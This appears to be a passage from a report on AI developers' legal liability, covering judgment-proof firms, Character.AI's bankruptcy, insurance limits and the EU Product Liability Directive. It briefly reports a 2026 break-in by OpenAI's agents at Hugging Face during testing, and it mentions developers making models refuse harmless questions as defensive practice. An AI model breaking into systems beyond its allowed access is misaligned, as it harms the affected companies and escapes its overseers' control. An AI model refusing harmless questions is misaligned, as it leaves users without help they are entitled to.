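Two studies show that companies pollute more when they can avoid paying for the damage. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Pat Akey and Ian Appel, 2021) examines a change in when parent companies must pay for their subsidiaries' pollution. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US Supreme Court held that a parent is not liable for cleaning up a subsidiary's site merely because it controls the subsidiary. It is liable only if it ran the polluting plant itself or abused the separation between the two companies. Some federal appeals courts had previously made parents pay more readily, so the ruling increased parents' protection more in some parts of the country than in others.

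Where protection increased, subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% compared with other plants. The plants did not produce more, and Akey and Appel attribute the increase to lower spending on pollution controls, which Shavell's model predicts. The effect is moderate, perhaps because environmental regulators still monitored the plants. An AI developer that placed a risky product in a thinly funded subsidiary would usually face less regulation than a chemical plant does.

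Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) examines the opposite change. Oil companies in Texas must plug their wells when production ends, but small companies often went bankrupt first and left the state with the bill. From 2001 Texas phased in a rule that every operator post a bond, which most had previously been able to avoid. Under a bond, an insurer pays if the operator does not. About 6% of producers left the industry almost at once, mostly companies that tended to have poor environmental records, and larger companies took over most of their wells. Operators abandoned roughly 70% fewer wells each year, and violations of water protection rules also declined.

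Boomhower's result is encouraging because the bond improved safety without requiring regulators to specify how companies should drill. But plugging a well is a routine job with a known cost, so an insurer can easily price a bond. Neither study concerns a disaster that even the largest companies couldn't pay for.

### Character.AI runs out of money

A developer can become unable to pay long before it causes a catastrophe. Investors valued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, at more than $1 billion in March 2023, when it had no revenue (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). The company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million of debt.

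Lawsuits were a secondary cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company blamed high development costs. It had spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, and in August 2026 it was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company said that "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" had contributed. A company losing money this fast has little left to pay damages, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it less reason to take care.

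The company had agreed in January to settle with several families, but it still faced private lawsuits alleging that its chatbots had pushed children to suicide and self-harm. US states and foreign regulators were also investigating it. Bankruptcy automatically pauses most private suits against a company. People with injury claims then normally share what is left after lenders with collateral and bankruptcy costs are paid. The early filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed did not explain how the company would treat the lawsuits.

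Character.AI is selling its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), so a buyer can run the app without taking on the earlier lawsuits. *Disney Wants Character.AI's Tech Without Its Lawsuits* (Park, 2026) cites a Wired report that Disney had asked the company to file for bankruptcy for this reason. Buyers pay more for assets that come without lawsuits, so a sale like this can raise more money for creditors, but it can also let those who created the danger sell the product at a better price.

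The auction produced two winning bids, according to a company statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). One was more than $32 million for the app, its AI models and the brand. The other was $20 million from Disney for a licence to some of the technology and certain other assets. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that only $24.7 million of the bid for the app is cash. The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

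Together the bids come to about $52 million, or 40 percent of the $129 million in compensation that the jury set in *Benavides*. Suppose the bankruptcy costs $12 million, leaving $40 million. If people with injury claims worth $110 million shared that with lenders owed $50 million, in proportion to their claims, everyone would get 25 cents on the dollar. If the lenders had collateral covering the full $50 million, they would be paid first, and the injured would get only what the company's insurance covered.

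Google, which had licensed the startup's model and rehired its founders, can still pay. Its parent company, Alphabet, earns more than $100 billion a year, and a bankruptcy does not normally protect other defendants. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) found no admission of liability in the court filings. But Google joined the January settlement, so those families did not have to depend on the startup alone.

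How much more a victim can collect when a co-defendant is solvent depends on the state. In Florida each defendant usually pays only its own share of the fault, which is why Tesla owed a third of the compensation in *Benavides*. If a Florida jury awarded $10 million and found Character Technologies 80% responsible and Google 20%, the family would collect $2 million from Google and, at 25 cents on the dollar, another $2 million of the $8 million Character Technologies owed. Some other states would let the family collect the full $10 million from Google.

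A large company that might have to pay for harms a startup causes has a reason to check how the startup uses its technology. It also has a reason to limit its ties to the startup, because a supplier that sold only standard cloud computing, without licensing deals or shared staff, would be much harder to sue.

### Why insurance fills little of the gap

Insurance could let a company pay for more harm than its own assets would cover, but Shavell shows that a company with few assets has less reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 insures against $100,000 of liability, 70% of the premium pays for losses the victims would otherwise have borne. For the developer with $50 billion, a fair premium for $1 trillion of coverage would be $100 million a year, and $95 million of that would pay for harm its own assets could not cover.

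Insurance improves safety only if the insurer can see how careful the customer is. An insurer that can check for a safety device will charge less to companies that have one. But in Shavell's example of a nuclear plant, the insurer may be unable to tell how well the operators are trained, so the utility has less reason to train them once it is insured. Insurers of AI developers may have the same trouble judging whether safety tests were thorough or just numerous.

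Catastrophes are also hard to insure because one failure can produce many claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses that use AI systems, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the total will be near $100 million nearly every year and will very rarely exceed $130 million. If all the businesses use the same model and any failure hits all of them at once, the average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other.

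| | Independent losses | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss a year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Money the insurer must have available | about $130 million | $10 billion |
| Premium if spare capital costs 5% a year | about $102 million | about $595 million |

Businesses that rely on one AI model would therefore pay almost six times as much for the same average protection. The CrowdStrike outage shows that such losses are realistic. The insurance market cannot cover very large catastrophes, because the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, held only a little over $700 billion of capital in total in 2025.

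Some insurers have begun to withdraw coverage for AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. Berkley's exclusion applied to any actual or alleged use of AI. Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by one developer that caused 10,000 losses at once.

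Other insurers are selling new cover for AI risks. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the startup Armilla began selling policies through Lloyd's of London for losses caused by AI errors. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) explains that insurers can manage such risks when they can identify the victims and measure the loss. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one of its sources put the amount much lower. The $300 million figure is a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay authors over pirated books.

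### Suing over a risk that has not yet caused harm

Charging a company for risk in advance would avoid much of the judgment-proof problem. A developer that can't pay $1 trillion after a catastrophe could easily pay $100 million a year for a 1-in-10,000 chance of one. But people generally can't sue for damages over risk alone.

Plaintiffs in federal court must show standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The leading recent case is *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had compared only customers' first and last names with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It wrongly marked 8,185 members of a class action as possible matches. One of them, Sergio Ramirez, found out when a car dealer refused to sell to him. TransUnion had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of the class members to other businesses,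 and the Supreme Court held 5–4 that only those members could recover damages for the false alerts. The other 6,332 had faced a risk that TransUnion would send their reports, but for most of them the risk had not led to any injury.

The Court said that people may still be able to get an order to prevent future harm if the harm is sufficiently imminent and substantial. Catastrophic risks rarely meet that standard before it is too late. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy*, two men tried to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. The Ninth Circuit ruled against them in 2010, holding that a speculative fear of future harm does not give anyone standing to sue.

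Unlike the physicists in Geneva, several AI executives have said that their own technology could threaten humanity. But Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that some lawyers doubt anyone could use the courts to prevent an AI disaster. A plaintiff would have to connect the general danger to a particular company's model and show that a court order would reduce the danger.

State courts do not have to follow the federal rule. North Carolina's highest court held in 2021 that the state constitution requires no factual injury when a statute gives someone the right to sue. A California appeals court, however, rejected a claim in 2022 because the violation had done no concrete harm. Even when a state court hears the case, negligence and product liability normally require an injury. The main exceptions are narrow, such as medical monitoring for people exposed to a toxic substance, or court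 orders against an activity that is about to become a public nuisance.

### When the harm crosses borders

A catastrophe would probably hurt people in many countries, all of them competing for the same company's assets. They would also have to settle which country's courts can hear the case and which law applies. Tran shows that these questions arise even in small disputes. An Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal, but never pursued the claim. If he had won in Australia, he might still have struggled to collect in the United States, where courts may not enforce foreign defamation judgments that protect speech less than American law does.

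Tran also describes a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American developer's freely available model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, patients can sue the local company, but it is unsettled whether they can also sue the American developer. The local company probably has fewer assets. Countries also differ in how much they award for an injury and how well their courts function, so a developer may expect to pay much less for a death in one country than for the same death in another.

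The 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, shows how these problems combine. A pesticide plant run by an Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide released toxic gas that killed thousands of people and injured hundreds of thousands. Victims sued the parent company in New York, where awards are far higher, but in 1986 a federal judge sent the cases to India. The Indian government had sought more than $3 billion but settled in 1989 for $470 million, although Union Carbide could have paid considerably more.

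### How much harm liability can reach

Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey take a more favourable view of tort law in a RAND report, *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024). They conclude that developers already face considerable liability if they fail to take adequate precautions, and that those who fall behind the industry's leading safety practices are more likely to lose in court. They are less certain about developers' liability when criminals misuse a model to cause harm, because the law may vary greatly from state to state.

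This is persuasive for harms that a developer can pay for, and a rich company can pay for some very large ones. The oil company BP has paid about $65 billion over the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill and is still in business. An AI developer of similar wealth would have strong reasons to prevent a cyberattack that did $10 billion of physical damage, if victims could trace the attack to its model and convince a court that the misuse was foreseeable.

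Even a large company can reach the limit sooner. Pacific Gas and Electric, California's biggest utility, filed for bankruptcy in 2019 with an estimated $30 billion in wildfire liability. It later set up a $13.5 billion trust for the victims and funded half of it with its own shares, so part of their compensation depended on the future profits of the company that had harmed them. A single large verdict could bankrupt a startup like Character Technologies.

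Ramakrishnan and colleagues mainly ask whether courts would hold a developer liable, while the judgment-proof problem is that a liable developer may be unable to pay the full damages. Both accounts can be right. If a catastrophe caused $1 trillion in damages, a developer with $50 billion might well lose every case, and the victims would still go without 95% of what they were owed.

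## Which AI harms does European Union law compensate?

The *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive (PLD), makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products. It counts software and AI systems as products, whereas American courts are still deciding case by case whether a chatbot is one. The directive applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under a 1985 directive whose drafters had physical goods in mind.

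The PLD makes it easier to claim for injuries, but it leaves out purely financial losses, invasions of privacy and discrimination. In 2022 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive (AILD), that would have helped with some of those claims, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### The damage that counts

| Loss | Does the PLD cover it? |
|---|---|
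| Death or bodily injury | Yes |
| Psychological harm | Only if it is a medically recognised condition |
| Damage to property | Yes, except the defective product itself and property used only for work |
| Destroyed or corrupted data | Yes, unless the victim uses the data for work, even partly |
| Pure economic loss | No |
| Invasion of privacy or discrimination | Not by itself |

Victims can recover financial losses only if those losses result from damage on this list, such as wages lost because of an injury. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies this rule to AI agents. A company that sells an agent under its own brand has to pay if a defect in the agent injures someone, but not if the agent only loses the customer's money.

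The PLD protects data less than property. If a faulty update ruins a laptop that a freelance designer uses both for work and at home, the designer can claim for the laptop and for the family photographs on it, but not for files used for both purposes. Welingelichte Kringen's *Wist een software-update je foto's?* (2026) uses a similar example, an app that empties someone's photo library. A claim for lost photographs may still be worth little, because people who can restore the files from a free backup have suffered no financial loss, and sentimental value counts only where national law allows damages for it.

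Companies cannot claim for their own losses under the Product Liability Directive (PLD), because it protects only people. But an injured person's health insurer can often take over their claim, so a developer may have to pay for an injury even if the victim never sues.

### What makes software defective

The PLD covers software however it reaches the user, including through the cloud, and free products that a business supplies. It does not treat information as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that wrong advice does not make a newspaper a defective product. An Austrian newspaper column had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a severe skin reaction.

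A chatbot developer could argue that a harmful answer is only information too. The injured person has a good reply in the PLD's preamble, under which a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour stays liable for harm that behaviour causes. A chatbot also generates its answer as it runs, whereas a newspaper prints text that somebody has already written. The injured person's reading seems better, but no court has yet ruled on it. Judge Conway faced much the same problem in *Garcia*, when she separated the Character.AI app's design from the ideas its characters expressed.

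A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public has a right to expect or that the law requires. This is close to the American consumer expectations test, and the injured person does not have to propose an alternative design. Courts must consider foreseeable misuse, including how children behave, and the product's ability to keep learning after release. A warning cannot make an unsafe product safe, so a notice that answers may be wrong would not be enough to protect a chatbot company. The release of a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective, but an injured person could cite the release alongside other evidence.

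Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity. If a company builds that software into a product it sells, the company is liable for defects in the software, but the volunteers who wrote it are not. The exemption ends when the supplier charges a price, or takes personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security or compatibility. It is less clear whether the exemption applies when a large company gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services. An injured person would argue that this is a commercial activity, and the company would respond that it earned nothing from the model itself.

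Manufacturers of physical goods can normally escape liability by proving that a defect arose after the product left their control. Software companies mostly can't, because they keep control of a product for as long as they can update it. They are liable for defects that an update introduces and for failing to supply an update needed for safety. But a user who carelessly ignores an available update may receive less compensation.

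### How a victim proves the claim

The injured person must still prove the damage, the defect and the causal link, but the PLD helps in two ways.

If the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court can order only what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees the documents. This is a major change in countries where parties to a lawsuit seldom had to hand over internal documents. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) adds that in many EU countries, companies could have to disclose advice from their in-house lawyers.

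Courts must also presume some facts unless the company disproves them.

- *Defect.* The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose evidence it should have disclosed, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- *Causation.* Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if defects of that kind typically do.
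- *Very difficult cases.* If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely.

The rule for very difficult cases matters most for AI. One of the PLD's examples is a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. But the PLD does not define "likely". In the earlier example of a disease with other possible causes, there was a 37.5% chance that the product had caused any one patient's illness. A court could reasonably decide that this is too low to count as "likely".

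### Defences and deadlines

Under the development-risk defence, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, so a developer cannot rely on its own ignorance. If ordinary testing would have shown that a model tended to encourage users' suicidal intentions, the defect was discoverable, even if researchers cannot explain why the model gave a particular answer.

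Countries can reject this defence, and Finland does. In August 2026, Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, listed nine countries that had chosen to keep the defence, including Germany and the Netherlands. A developer could therefore owe damages to a Finnish user injured by an undiscoverable defect but not to a German user with the same injury.

Injured people have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation also ends 10 years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if a bodily or psychological injury was slow to appear. For a chatbot released in January 2027, those final deadlines would be January 2037 and January 2052. The extension does not apply to lost data or damaged property. It also does little to restore the company's incentive to prevent harm, because a payment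 due in 25 years costs it little today.

Ordinary updates do not restart the 10-year period, but a substantial modification does, because the law treats the modified product as new. Unless product safety rules set a different threshold, a modification is substantial if the original risk assessment did not foresee it and it creates or increases a danger. Replacing the model behind an app with a far more capable one may well meet this test. The same test determines which directive applies to a chatbot that was already on sale before the PLD's starting date. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that changes after that date may bring an older product under the PLD.

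### Where the PLD applies in December 2026

Each of the 27 member states has to turn the PLD into national law by 9 December 2026. In late summer, Reed Smith found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, 12 other countries had draft laws, seven had taken only early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament then passed its law in October, and it takes effect on 9 December (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Northern Ireland also has to apply the PLD by that date (CMS, *Transposition Time Updates*).

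Austria will be late in passing its law to implement the PLD. The public consultation closed on 12 November, and Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, found that no government bill was pending in parliament on 4 December. A directive binds governments, so an injured person generally cannot enforce it directly against a company. Austrian judges must interpret existing law in line with the PLD as far as the wording of that law permits, but Austria's current act defines a product as a physical thing. Someone injured by software alone might therefore have to sue the Austrian state for failing to pass the new law in time.

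Countries may not make their rules stricter or weaker than the PLD except where it allows them to, but their rules are still diverging. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make the presumption for very difficult cases easier to obtain. Denmark would let courts order companies to compile new documents from existing information, while Finland would limit orders to the way a company presents evidence it already has. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that such differences may lead claimants to sue in the country whose rules favour them most.

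The new directive originally covered products that reached the market after 9 December, and the 1985 directive covered those that reached it before that day, so neither applied to a product released on 9 December. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed the gap by changing the date to 8 December. Judgments under the new directive will come much later, since an injury, a lawsuit and probably an appeal have to come first.

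### A psychiatric injury linked to a chatbot

Suppose a 16-year-old in Germany develops psychosis after months of talking to a companion chatbot released in 2027, and a doctor diagnoses the condition and prescribes treatment. The Product Liability Directive (PLD) covers this injury, but not loneliness or distress without a recognised illness.

The family would ask the court to order the developer to disclose its safety tests and records of similar complaints. The family could argue that the public expects a chatbot for teenagers not to reinforce delusions, and that teenagers foreseeably ignore instructions. If the developer withheld the tests, the court would presume a defect. If it disclosed them and they were too complex to settle the matter, the family would need to show only that the defect was a likely cause. The developer could still argue that the illness began before the teenager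 used the product.

This legal position is stronger than an American family's, but the award would probably be much smaller. National law sets the amount, and European courts rarely award punitive damages. If the teenager died, German courts would use about €10,000 as a guide for a close relative's grief. In *Benavides*, the Florida jury set the parents' damages at $59 million before the reduction for the driver's fault. A developer could therefore lose more often in Germany than in Florida and still expect to pay far less.

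### A large cyberattack

Suppose criminals use an AI model to write malware that shuts down hospitals and companies in several European countries, causing €2 billion of harm.

| Loss | Amount | Covered by the PLD? |
|---|---|---|
| Lost income of companies and hospitals | €1,500 million | No |
| Destroyed company and hospital data | €300 million | No |
| Leaked medical records | €100 million | No |
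| Deaths and injuries of patients | €90 million | Yes |
| Damage to private devices and files | €10 million | Yes |

Even if every eligible victim won, the developer would pay €100 million, or 5% of the harm. That amount includes nothing for the leaked records, because the Product Liability Directive (PLD) covers the destruction of data but not leaks.

Patients who never used the model can sue, since the PLD protects anyone injured by a defective product. But they would also have to show that the model was defective. Courts judge safety by reasonably foreseeable use, which includes misuse only if it is "not unreasonable under the circumstances". The developer would argue that organised crime does not fit that description. The victims could answer that the public expects a powerful model to refuse such requests, especially if the developer had tested for them.

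A claim against the company that made the hospital's software may be easier. Under the PLD, a security weakness can make a product defective, and the fact that a criminal exploited it does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can collect the full amount from any of them.

The PLD also forbids countries to cap a company's liability. German law previously limited a manufacturer's liability for injuries from one defect to €85 million. In the German parliament's register of lobbyists (Lobbyregister des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), the Federation of German Industries objects to losing such limits. Even without a cap, victims can't collect damages from a company that has no money to pay them. Countries may, but don't have to, set up funds to compensate victims of insolvent companies, preferably without using taxpayers' money.

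An attack during testing, such as the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, would be even harder to bring under the PLD. Hugging Face could not claim under the PLD for any of its losses because it is a company. An injured person's claim would also fail if the developer proved that it had neither put the system on the EU market nor used it commercially there. The interview podcast *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir 2026) includes incidents of this kind in the case for new liability rules.

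### A biased hiring system

A 55-year-old applies for 40 jobs through the same AI screening tool, which rejects her each time because it scores older applicants lower. Her main losses are the salary she might have earned and the insult of unequal treatment, and the Product Liability Directive (PLD) covers neither. If the rejections made her clinically depressed, she could try to claim for that illness, but she would have to persuade a court that the screening tool was unsafe, and proving that it treated her unfairly would not be enough.

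Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor in Vienna, explains why such cases need a different kind of liability. She separates *safety risks*, such as death, injury and property damage, from *fundamental-rights risks*, such as discrimination, manipulation and excessive surveillance. Strict liability suits safety risks because a broken leg is a harm no matter who caused it or why. Rejecting a job applicant is a legal wrong only if the reason was unlawful, so a court has to examine how someone behaved. If a developer were strictly liable for every rejection, it would owe money even to applicants the employer had good reason to reject.

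Some harms fall on both sides of Wendehorst's distinction. A chatbot that manipulates a user into dependence interferes with the user's freedom and may also cause a psychiatric illness, but the PLD would cover only the illness.

### How the AI Liability Directive would have helped

The AILD would have applied to claims based on fault, meaning that someone had acted carelessly or broken a legal duty. National law would have determined which losses counted, so the AILD could have helped with claims for discrimination and financial loss in countries that already allowed them. Both companies and individuals could have used it. The rejected applicant's case would have gone through four steps.

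1. She would ask the employer and the tool's developer for evidence about the system. If they refused and her claim was plausible, a court could order them to disclose it, because the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, classes hiring tools as high-risk.
2. If they disobeyed, the court would presume that they had breached their duty of care.
3. If they had breached a duty meant to prevent this kind of harm, such as checking training data for bias, and the breach had probably influenced the tool's decision, the court would presume that it had done so.
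4. She would still have to prove that the decision caused her loss, and that national law compensates such a loss.

The presumption in the third step would have addressed what outsiders find hardest to prove. An applicant can show that a developer never checked its data and that the tool rejected her, but she would struggle to show that a check would have changed her score.

Philipp Hacker, a German law professor, called the Commission's two proposals half-hearted, arguing that they relied on disclosure and narrow presumptions instead of a full set of liability rules. Under the AILD, only people harmed by high-risk systems could have demanded evidence, which would have left out most users of general chatbots. Claimants would also have faced 27 different national laws on fault. In a 2024 assessment for the European Parliament, Hacker recommended turning the AILD into a single regulation on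 software liability that also covered general-purpose AI.

Industry groups argued that the EU did not need the AILD. The PLD and the AI Act were already coming, national fault law already applied to AI, and nobody yet knew whether these laws would leave some victims without compensation. They also warned that another directive would mean more litigation, higher insurance costs and more demands for trade secrets. The argument for waiting was reasonable, because it is difficult to design a presumption that depends on breaches of the AI Act before companies have begun to comply with that Act. The argument about cost was weaker, since the AILD would have created no new kind of liability. It would have raised developers' costs mainly by letting people win valid claims that they could not otherwise prove.

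### Withdrawal and the attempt to bring it back

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the AILD, saying it foresaw no agreement. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the decision to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. Axel Voss, the German centre-right politician who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, called the withdrawal a strategic mistake. Consumer organisations also objected, while CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, welcomed the withdrawal.

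In a 2025 study for the European Parliament, law professor Andrea Bertolini rejects both the AILD and leaving the law as it is. He argues that adding presumptions to national fault laws would have kept Europe's rules fragmented and uncertain. He also doubts that the PLD will work well for AI, because it requires victims to prove a defect. He proposes strict liability for high-risk AI systems, under which every victim could sue a single operator, the party that controls the system and profits from it. The operator could then recover money from others in the supply chain.

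Under Bertolini's plan, victims would not have to work out which company made the mistake. The plan's effect on developers would depend on the contracts between the companies involved. If a hospital were the operator and its contract capped what the developer owed, the hospital would pay for most failures of the model, and the developer would have little more reason to prevent them. Wendehorst's objection also applies, because strict liability does not fit a harm that depends on whether a decision was lawful.

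The dispute returned to the European Parliament in October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba of the Socialists and Democrats called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and wanted the directive back, according to Stanciuc. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, asked for a law that would also cover the development and testing of AI, which would go well beyond the withdrawn directive. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. But the Act relies mainly on regulators and gives victims no general right to damages, and Parliament has agreed to delay a core part of it.

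### What other European law covers

People with claims outside the PLD can still use national fault law. French law requires anyone who causes damage through fault to compensate for it, even if the damage is purely financial. German law normally protects a list of interests such as life, health and property. Without a contract, a person who loses savings by following an AI adviser might therefore have a claim in France but not in Germany. In both countries the claimant would have to prove fault without the help the AILD would have given.

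*Data-protection law* allows compensation for distress as well as financial loss. The Austrian postal service used an algorithm to estimate people's political sympathies, and a man it linked to a party he disliked sued for €1,000. In his case, the Court of Justice held in 2023 that a claimant must have suffered damage as well as a breach of the law, but that the damage need not be serious. In 2024, in a case about a leak of Facebook users' details, Germany's highest civil court held that merely losing control of personal data counts as damage. It suggested that about €100 might be appropriate. At that rate, a leak affecting six million people could cost €600 million if they all claimed, but very few people would go to court alone for €100.

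The same law can help the rejected job applicant get evidence. A phone company refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check, and in 2025 the Court of Justice held that she had a right to an understandable explanation of how the system had used her data. If software rejects a job applicant without any real human involvement, the applicant could ask for a similar explanation.

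*Equality law* deals with discrimination directly. Once an applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. Those facts are hard to find. In 2012 the Court of Justice considered the case of Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer whom a German company had twice rejected without an interview. It ruled that she had no right to learn whom the company had hired, but that a court could treat the company's silence as one sign of discrimination.

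Equality law also gives the developer of a hiring tool only a weak incentive, because the applicant normally sues the employer. In Germany, an applicant who would not have got the job anyway can receive at most three months' salary for the insult of discrimination, and usually has to claim within two months of the rejection. An employer that pays could demand reimbursement from the developer or change supplier, but a small business may lack the power to negotiate a right to reimbursement. In the United States, by contrast, the job applicant Derek Mobley was able to sue the developer, Workday.

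A 2020 directive on *representative actions*, Europe's nearest equivalent to the American class action, lets approved bodies such as consumer associations sue on behalf of many people. They can sue under the PLD, data-protection law and the AI Act, among other laws. Each country decides whether consumers must opt in to an action or are included unless they opt out, but people who live abroad must always opt in. The directive does not allow punitive damages, and the losing side normally pays the winner's costs, which makes weak cases risky to bring. After the ruling on the Facebook leak, Germany's consumer federation sued Meta so that one court could decide the questions common to all the users.

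The 2020 directive on collective claims protects people as consumers, so it would do little for companies that lost income in a cyberattack or for most rejected job applicants. The proposed AI Liability Directive (AILD) would have joined the list of laws that consumer bodies can enforce through collective claims, so its withdrawal also removed that route.

Consumer bodies can also ask a court to stop an unlawful practice without proving that anyone suffered a loss. If a chatbot company used manipulation that the AI Act bans, an association could act before any user had a diagnosis. The company would then have to change its product, but it would owe no damages for past manipulation.

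## Do companies change their safety work in response to liability?

Liability makes AI safer only if developers respond to it in ways that reduce harm. Most of the evidence on how people respond to liability comes from medicine and manufacturing, where researchers have decades of claims to study. This evidence suggests that liability often changes behaviour without measurably improving safety.

### Doctors whose patients cannot sue

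Most studies of medical liability compare places or years with different levels of liability. The US military allows a sharper comparison because active-duty service members cannot sue over care they receive from military doctors on a base, while dependants, retirees and anyone treated at a civilian hospital can. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used these rules to estimate how much care doctors provide because they fear lawsuits.

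Military and civilian hospitals may differ in other ways, so the study compares the gap in care between them for service members, who can't sue over care on base, with the gap for dependants, who can sue in both places. If dependants received 10% less care on base than off it and service members received 15% less, the 10% would come from differences between the hospitals and the other five percentage points from immunity. Frakes and Gruber also studied what happened when base hospitals closed and many service members moved to civilian hospitals, where they could sue.

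The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) reports that both methods gave about the same answer. Patients who could not sue received roughly 5% less hospital care and 22% less diagnostic testing. The data did not show that they were more likely to die or return to hospital. Military doctors are more likely to earn a salary than other doctors, and service members are healthier than most patients, so the effect could differ outside the military.

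Fear of lawsuits does not always lead to more treatment. Frakes and Gruber (2020), in *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices*, found suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits increased the use of caesareans, again without measurable harm to patients. If doctors behaved like the obstetrician in Porat's example, who chooses a caesarean to avoid a lawsuit, immunity would have reduced caesareans.

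*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies of whether greater liability is associated with better care. Some studies appear in more than one row below.

| Outcome | Studies | Found no association | Found some evidence of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstetric outcomes, such as birth injuries | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths outside obstetrics | 20 | 15 | 5 |
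| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as patient satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

An editorial in the same issue of the medical journal JAMA, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), argues that the review may have been biased toward finding no effect because it grouped subtle changes in state law with more direct measures of liability, such as claims and insurance premiums. Doctors often know little about the law, so a reform may not change their behaviour even if a lawsuit would.

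*Fear and Defensive Medicine* studies how doctors in one Chinese city responded to lawsuits. They turned away high-risk patients, operated less and ordered more tests, but their patients did no better. The reaction spread to departments that had not been sued and faded within ten weeks. It was about as strong when the hospital won as when it lost, and a violent attack on a colleague had a much larger effect. Doctors seem to have reacted mainly out of fear rather than because of the cost.

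Frakes and Jena (2016) report the most encouraging result for liability, that treatment may improve when a state holds doctors to a higher clinical standard. They found no sign that care got worse when states capped damages. The standard courts apply may therefore affect care more than the size of the damages they award.

Medicine is an imperfect guide to how AI developers will respond to liability. Insurers pay most malpractice claims, and a doctor's premium often depends more on specialty and region than on that doctor's record. An AI developer bears more of the cost of its own mistakes. It can also change a model for every user at once, whereas a hospital has to change the habits of hundreds of people. Both differences make liability more likely to improve safety. But a developer can also practise its own version of defensive medicine by adding warnings that few users read or refusing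 harmless questions.

### Does product liability make products safer?

In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) doubt that liability adds much to the safety of widely sold products, because customers already avoid products with a bad reputation and regulators already set safety standards for many products. Liability is worth its cost only if it prevents enough of the remaining harm, and by some estimates half of every dollar of compensation goes to administration. Polinsky and Shavell rely mainly on studies of three industries in which lawsuits became much more common.

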